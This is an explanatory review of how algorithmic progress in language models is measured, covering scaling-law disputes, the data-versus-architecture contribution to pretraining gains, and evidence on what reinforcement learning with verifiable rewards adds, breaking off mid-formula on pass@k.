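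Some evidence suggests that the error makes progress look too fast. Experiments with fixed methods give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for data, while the regression gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so an error of that size would overstate the rate about ninefold. Because the gain compounds, dividing the rate by nine would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill presents this as only a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the scale of the models in their dataset.

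Other methods haven't narrowed the range much. Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and found that they run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Some estimates track how the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time, a method that can be very inaccurate when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. The review's author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 regression, guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

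### Searching for the gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by training models with old and new components. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and retuned the learning rate. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
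|---|---|
| Normalise the numbers entering each layer instead of those leaving it | 1.87 |
| Replace simple gradient descent with AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encode word order by rotation instead of fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Use a newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Change the learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before transformers. An LSTM processes one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can directly use every earlier token. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

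The changes therefore interact, though it is unclear how strongly. The measured totals come from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, they got 5.9 for the whole transition and 2.7 for the post-2017 changes. The 2.7 figure is not far below 3.55.

Published estimates for the untested components add factors of about 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the gains from the tested components gives about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the overall gain to be explained.

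### How a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues used only about 10¹⁵ FLOP per model in their own ablations. They proposed that the missing gain appears only at larger scales, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of compute, C. Suppose it is (C/a)^(−α) for the old method and (C/b)^(−β) for the new one, where a and b are the amounts of compute at which each method's reducible loss equals 1. If the compute-equivalent gain is f, the new method needs only C/f to match the old method at C:

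(C / (f × b))^(−β) = (C/a)^(−α)

Raising both sides to the power −1/β and rearranging gives

f(C) = C^(1 − α/β) × a^(α/β) / b

If the exponents α and β are equal, the two methods' lines are parallel and C cancels out, so the gain is the constant a/b. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain rises with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They estimated the unavoidable loss at 1.9 and found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The exponent on C in the formula is therefore about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 (the total loss of 5.3 used above) and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Extending the lines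 to 2017 levels of compute gave a gain of about 77 times.

Undoing the four post-2017 changes only moved the transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. Switching optimizers also made little difference to the exponent. These improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

Other estimates of the transformer's gain are mostly lower than 77-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that the gain depends on compute, and estimated it at 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper. Ho and colleagues' regression gave 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7), though they also cite an earlier comparison of translation models that found 61-fold.

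### Kaplan and Chinchilla: a scaling sweep that misled

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. It found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text.

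Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that the optimal model size and number of training tokens each scale with compute to the power of about 0.5, so both should grow about 3.2-fold when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

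Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's result was off because every run had used the same long learning-rate schedule, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. That is a real flaw, but it turned out to explain little of the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up step by step:

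| Set-up | Exponent for the best number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's original set-up | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop that last change, and tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than Kaplan and colleagues' published exponent of 0.73 because they adjusted that exponent for batch size. Their own unadjusted figure was 0.88.

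The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Leaving it out of the compute count misses about 10% of the compute in the larger models Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens. Small models needed extra text to get past it, which made it look as if the best amount of data hardly grows with compute. Kaplan's batches of half a million tokens also gave small models too few updates.

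Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They took the formula fitted to Chinchilla's data, left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and used only the range of model sizes Kaplan had used. This alone gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Like Porian and colleagues, they found that the learning-rate schedule had little effect.

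All of these errors were worst for the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the line. An error of the same proportion at every size would only have shifted it. As a result, the advice got worse the further developers extrapolated it. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice has held up better. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams also found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, although the best ratio between them depends on data quality.

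Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss to calculate how much extra compute Kaplan's advice requires. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data improves compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7, and the gain grows with the compute budget. But the calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice exactly. Following it at Gopher's budget would have produced a network of about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times Gopher's size. By the same formula, that network would have used about 14 times as much compute as necessary, compared with only about 4 times for Gopher.

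### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, a 3.7-fold gain from adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data, and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else, including mixture-of-experts. Before rounding, these factors multiply to a total gain of 3,360-fold.

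They attribute 88% of this gain to the two scale-dependent changes. Because the gains multiply, they calculate the shares from logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

This figure is a share of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The same two changes make up 72% of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The gap may be wider, because Gundlach and colleagues' total covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated their figure from 2014. If the compute required halved every eight months from 2012, the gain would be more than 90,000-fold.

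### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating the fitted lines to about 65,000 times more compute. At that range, small errors in slope greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

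The published total has also changed between versions. The first version extended the lines to about 10²³ FLOP and found a gain of over 20,000×. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930× for 2012 to 2023, and the current paper gives 3,360× for the same period.

The LSTM's slope may be unreliable because, like Kaplan's mistaken result, it comes from very small models. The LSTM may also be less well tuned than the transformer, even with a separate learning-rate search for each architecture, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs.

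However, the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage because they used sequences of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had compared the two architectures on sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, which have more preceding text to use.

The LSTM in these experiments also uses a pre-2017 design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised version is competitive with transformers. The measured gap therefore shows how far transformers surpassed the LSTMs of their day, but it can't show that a network has to attend to every earlier token to scale well.

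The 2.6-fold estimate for the gain from other changes may be too low. It includes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain also grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If either is right, an even larger part of past progress depended on scale.

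Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left out post-training. Epoch AI argues in its review that better data probably account for much of the measured progress, and the history of pretraining since 2019 allows a closer test of that possibility. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range they cover, but they don't give a precise estimate of how large it was by 2023.

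### Slower compute growth, slower measured progress

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and increases compute 4.1-fold each time, the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2×. A researcher who used LSTMs as the reference would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm had not changed.

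If compute only doubled each year, the apparent progress in this example would fall to roughly 30%, and if compute stopped growing, it would fall to zero. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore not assume that algorithmic progress will continue at its historical rate. The same caution applies to estimates of how quickly legal compute thresholds lose their effect.

Developers with little compute also gain less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Using figures from the first version of that paper, Forethought calculates that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the trend, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13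 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

Small developers still benefit from improvements that don't depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues found that these improvements gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 in their experiments with small language models, and concluded that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it.

### The software intelligence explosion

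These results also affect the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better training methods, which produce more capable AI researchers. The cycle then repeats without more computing hardware. Models of this process depend heavily on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

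Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, according to Epoch AI's review. They are based on efficiency improving about threefold a year, so using the review's guess of tenfold would raise them. But they also treat past progress as the result of research effort, sometimes combined with the compute used for experiments. If much of that progress came from larger training runs, research alone achieves less than these estimates imply, and an explosion at constant compute is less likely.

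One reply is that holding compute constant stops old gains from growing but doesn't prevent gains from new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that if everyone were still training LSTMs, discovering the transformer at 2023 levels of compute would immediately bring an efficiency gain of several hundredfold. AI researchers might find something comparable, but the historical record includes only two large scale-dependent changes, which is little evidence about how many more there are.

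Forethought adds that some methods that bring no benefit at smaller scales may become useful with more compute. There might therefore be more useful methods to discover in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷. On this view, slow past progress at constant compute is weak evidence about future progress.

Progress might also come from better data or reinforcement-learning tasks, which may not need larger training runs. Epoch AI notes in its review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

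Finding scale-dependent methods may also take a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods can look unimpressive in small experiments, and some might even reduce performance there. Researchers limited to small runs could therefore discard a method that would be as important as the transformer at larger scale.

Anson Ho doubts that large gains at constant compute are easy to find, because human researchers would probably have found them already, but concedes that much more capable AI researchers might succeed. After the review, Ho thought an explosion was less likely than before, but still saw about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

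## Language-model pretraining from 2019 to 2025: better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress left out datasets. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, had argued in 2025 that better data account for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Millidge thinks forecasters should treat data as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms.

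Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Their architectures and training methods are nearly the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which contain huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Millidge also cites AI companies' spending on data. Two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

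This evidence is suggestive but has many confounders. Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so a Qwen3 model uses more training compute than a Llama 2 model of the same size, and the two differ in post-training. The labelling money pays largely for expert answers and reinforcement-learning tasks, so it is weak evidence about pretraining. The argument also fits Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate less well, because that estimate is based on loss, and practice with exam questions may do little to help a model predict ordinary text.

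Millidge acknowledged that the argument rested mostly on experience and proposed testing it by training an old and a new model recipe, each on old data and on new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this test. They chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe here includes the optimizer, starting parameters and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture.

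The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a much larger part of the web, and its developers used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance.

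Patel and Han trained combinations of these at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the seven recipes and seven datasets at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, training each of the 49 combinations once.

They couldn't use loss to compare the results, because any held-out text would favour the datasets that resemble it. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they ran several seeds for some comparisons, though not for the grid.

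Patel and Han also tuned learning rates, which can determine which dataset performs better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version of DCLM with more of the duplicates removed. DCLM did better than the other version at one learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. As with optimizers, shared settings can favour some combinations over others, so the fairest grid would tune all 49 separately.

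To turn scores into compute-equivalent gains, a researcher plots score against compute for the old and new systems and measures the horizontal distance between the curves. This conversion magnifies noise in the scores. If ten times the compute adds 5 points, a 1-point error changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 1.6.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
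|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | About 15× |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. That ratio depends on the length of the period. If both yearly rates continued for another six years, it would rise to about 10. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, and on that scale data contributed about twice as much as the model recipes.

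### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are "mostly independent". They base this on an additive model, which gives each dataset and each recipe a fixed number of points and predicts every score by adding the two. The model explains 88% of the variance in the grid's scores.

An additive model can fit well even when the interaction is large. In the earlier example of changes A and B, most of the gain came from combining them. The best additive model for that example predicts scores of 35, 50, 50 and 65 instead of 40, 45, 45 and 70, yet it explains 82% of the variance. The remaining 12% of the variance in Patel and Han's grid could be noise, interaction or both, which can't be separated with only one run per combination.

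The joint gain is better evidence, and it suggests that the separate gains, measured in compute, are not independent. If they were, the joint gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15 from 2019 to 2025.

Scores can add up exactly while the compute gains fail to multiply. Suppose the old system would get these scores (the numbers are invented):

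| Compute used by the old system (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 40.0 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 42.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 45.0 |
| 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 47.5 |

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, new data add 5 points, a new recipe adds 2.5, and the two together add 7.5, so the scores show no interaction. The old system would need 10 times the compute to match the new data and 3.2 times to match the new recipe. Multiplying these factors predicts a joint compute gain of 32 times. But the old system needs only 18 times the compute to reach the joint score of 47.5, because its score rises more steeply with the logarithm of compute above 45. Score gains would add and compute gains would multiply only if every system's score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope.

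The shortfall in the real experiment, whatever its cause, affects how much credit the data and the recipe each get. If 12.0 and 3.7 are the gains from changing only the data or only the recipe in the 2019 system, then moving to the 2025 recipe after upgrading the data multiplies efficiency by only 15/12.0, or 1.25. Upgrading the data after the recipe multiplies it by 15/3.7, or about 4. Data contribute more in either order, so the main conclusion holds, but each multiplier depends on which change comes first.

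A 15-fold gain over six years is also small compared with the estimates in the previous section. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, the gain would have been 512-fold. The two figures use different metrics, but the experiment also leaves out some gains, which should lower its result. Its baseline, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so the experiment excludes the switch from LSTMs. It also can't detect gains that appear only in larger training runs.

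### Improvements that matter at larger scale

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant, because much of it made larger training runs possible. They take this argument from Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One example is QK norm, which rescales some of the numbers that a transformer uses to set how much attention each earlier token gets. Without it, these numbers can grow until training becomes unstable. Millidge considers QK norm vital for large models, but it hardly changes the loss of a small one, so a grid of small models would show almost no benefit from it.

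Mixture-of-experts networks are another example. According to Millidge, the largest have about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest ordinary networks have hundreds of billions. The 3.7-fold gain therefore measures how much newer recipes help small models, and it probably understates how much they help frontier models.

The estimated 12-fold gain from data may be too high for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can learn from poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the same pages many times.

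In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text, for as many passes over the data as helped. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five. Some models of that size also improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order.

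But Mohri and colleagues' own projection still favours some filtering at today's levels of compute. The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the archive. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, they put it near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. A loose filter could outperform a strict one with less compute than that.

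Some evidence also supports repeating good text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares German language models trained many times on a small, high-quality subset with models trained only on fresh, unfiltered text. The models trained on repeated text kept a clear lead on benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by loss and used far more compute relative to their supply of text, so both results can be right.

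The choice of data still matters in training runs well beyond 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three NVIDIA runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The models averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on ten tasks, depending on which filtered web dataset NVIDIA used. This 7-point range is larger than the gain from the architectural change that the paper was written to test. All three datasets are modern, so a comparison with 2019 data might show an even wider gap.

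The small budget may also hide an advantage of newer datasets, their larger size. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. As compute grows, strict filtering may help less and having more text may help more. Patel and Han's experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

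### How often small runs pick the right dataset

Developers choosing data for a large model usually test the candidates on small models and hope that the best dataset there will also be best for the large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it is. The team, led by Ai2, trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. Every dataset was a different mixture or filtered version of public text.

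Magnusson and colleagues then checked, for every pair of the 25 datasets, whether the better one at a small model size was also better at 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it, but none was more accurate for the same compute.

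These results are relevant to Patel and Han's experiment because a full 150-million-parameter run in DataDecide takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than Patel and Han's largest budget. The 1-billion-parameter runs take about 50 times as much, so a ranking of datasets at Patel and Han's scale should fairly often hold at 50 times the compute. The ranking of 2019 and 2025 data is probably more reliable than that of an average pair, because the difference between them is so large. But the 12-fold gain could change even if the order stays the same.

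Some of the errors come from chance. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores on most tasks had a standard deviation between random seeds of up to 2 points for some datasets. Other errors may reflect real reversals, in which one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones.

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula that ignores the dataset, whereas a company would tune it for the data it had chosen. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared the order with that of 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. Many datasets ranked differently when the small models were trained at a standard learning rate. Lowering that rate by a factor of 30 raised the correlation between the two rankings above 0.95. The low rate produces poor models, but it makes the comparison depend less on which dataset suits the chosen setting.

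If small experiments can find better data, AI systems may be able to do much of the work of improving pretraining data. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Faster experiments would not create more human-written text, though. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they think pretraining progress could stall if synthetic text turns out to be a poor supplement.

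### A different benchmark, a different winner

The Pile, a dataset that combines web pages with scientific papers, computer code and other specialised text, did poorly in Patel and Han's grid. They attribute this to OLMES, which favours prose like that found on ordinary web pages. Training on code does little to raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense. If they had tested programming instead, the Pile might have ranked much higher, and the estimated yearly gains from data would have been different.

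The newest datasets have the opposite advantage, because developers increasingly choose filters by training models on the filtered text and checking their benchmark scores. Models trained on such data should do well on similar benchmarks, so some of the 12-fold gain may reflect a closer match between the data and the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a little training on a test's format could erase most of the gap between older and newer models. Patel and Han did not equalize this training across models, so their experiment can't separate its effect from broader improvement.

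Millidge made a similar point, guessing that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people would want a model for that, and developers are right to choose data for the abilities that users value. But because they do, a figure such as 12-fold describes progress only on a chosen set of tasks.

Small models can't rank datasets on some tasks. In DataDecide, tiny models could predict the better dataset for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but models below the full size gave almost no useful signal for BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. On two programming tests, small models did no better than chance at picking the better dataset when answers were scored as right or wrong. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the models gave to the correct answer, the small models picked the better dataset about 80% of the time. The same change did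 not help on two maths tests, so experiments at this scale could reveal little about which data make a model better at maths.

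## Reasoning models: what reinforcement learning added

The largest jump in mathematics scores came from post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that performed about as well. Both companies attributed these results to reinforcement learning.

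DeepSeek's evidence was easier to interpret because it also trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning, while the pretraining loss of its base model stayed the same. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

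The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
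4. The software makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns only from solutions it already produces at least occasionally, which raises the question of how much reinforcement learning adds to what pretraining supplied.

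### Rewarding wrong and random answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rewards need to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and kept everything else the same. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
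|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Without the other rewards for comparison, it would have been natural to credit the whole gain to learning from correct answers.

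The result didn't carry over to other model families. Ai2's OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

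Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. If accuracy on each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, or half the gain from random rewards. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

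Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, so it is odd that they encourage any particular habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the upward pushes, but it does stop the downward ones at 0.68. Random pushes therefore tend to make the model's most likely choices even more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

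### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen had memorised many of the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

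This is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination involving the MATH dataset. Such leakage is more serious than training on the test task.

Wu and colleagues tested whether leakage explained the gains from random rewards by training the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from leakage rather than mathematical strength.

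However, their clean test used long calculations with decimal answers, which are unlike competition problems, so habits that help on MATH-500 might not help here even if there had been no leakage. The explanations are also compatible, because a memorised solution consists of the high-probability tokens that clipping favours. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, treats the dispute as open. It cites work that found gains from random rewards in other model families and argued that the clipping effect is too small to explain those gains.

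A model's state before training clearly affects how much training changes it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The paper suggests using random rewards to find out what a model could do after further training that contains no information about which answers are correct.

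The starting score in these experiments may also be too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, cites other papers that measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, whereas Shao and colleagues measured 49.4%. Starting from 64%, correct rewards would have added about 15 points and random ones about 7. The rest of each gain could come from the model learning to handle the prompt format, which a user can change without training the model.

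This matters beyond one model because Qwen had become the standard choice for academic work on reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use very little information about correct answers. Both improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not Llama or OLMo models. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

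### Thirty questions and one random seed

Many reported gains were also too small to distinguish from chance. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models repeatedly and found that changing only the random seed used to generate the answers shifted scores by 5 to 15 points.

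Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also changed some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed one score by 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 30 runs on tests this small and choosing the best temperature separately for each model.

They then retested published models under standard conditions. OpenRS3's score on AIME 2024 fell from the reported 46.7% to 29.7%, and DeepScaleR's fell from 43.1% to 37.0%. DeepScaleR and two other models were significantly better than the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 they had started from, but most models that had started from it were not.

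These results provide little evidence about R1 itself, because the small models had already learned from R1's written reasoning and had less left to gain. When researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models, it produced significant gains, but these were often no larger than Alibaba's gains from ordinary fine-tuning. The gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025. Models fine-tuned on the written reasoning of stronger models generalized better to the newer test.

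### Many attempts at the same problem

A real improvement in scores could still come from using old abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

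1 − (1 − p)^k

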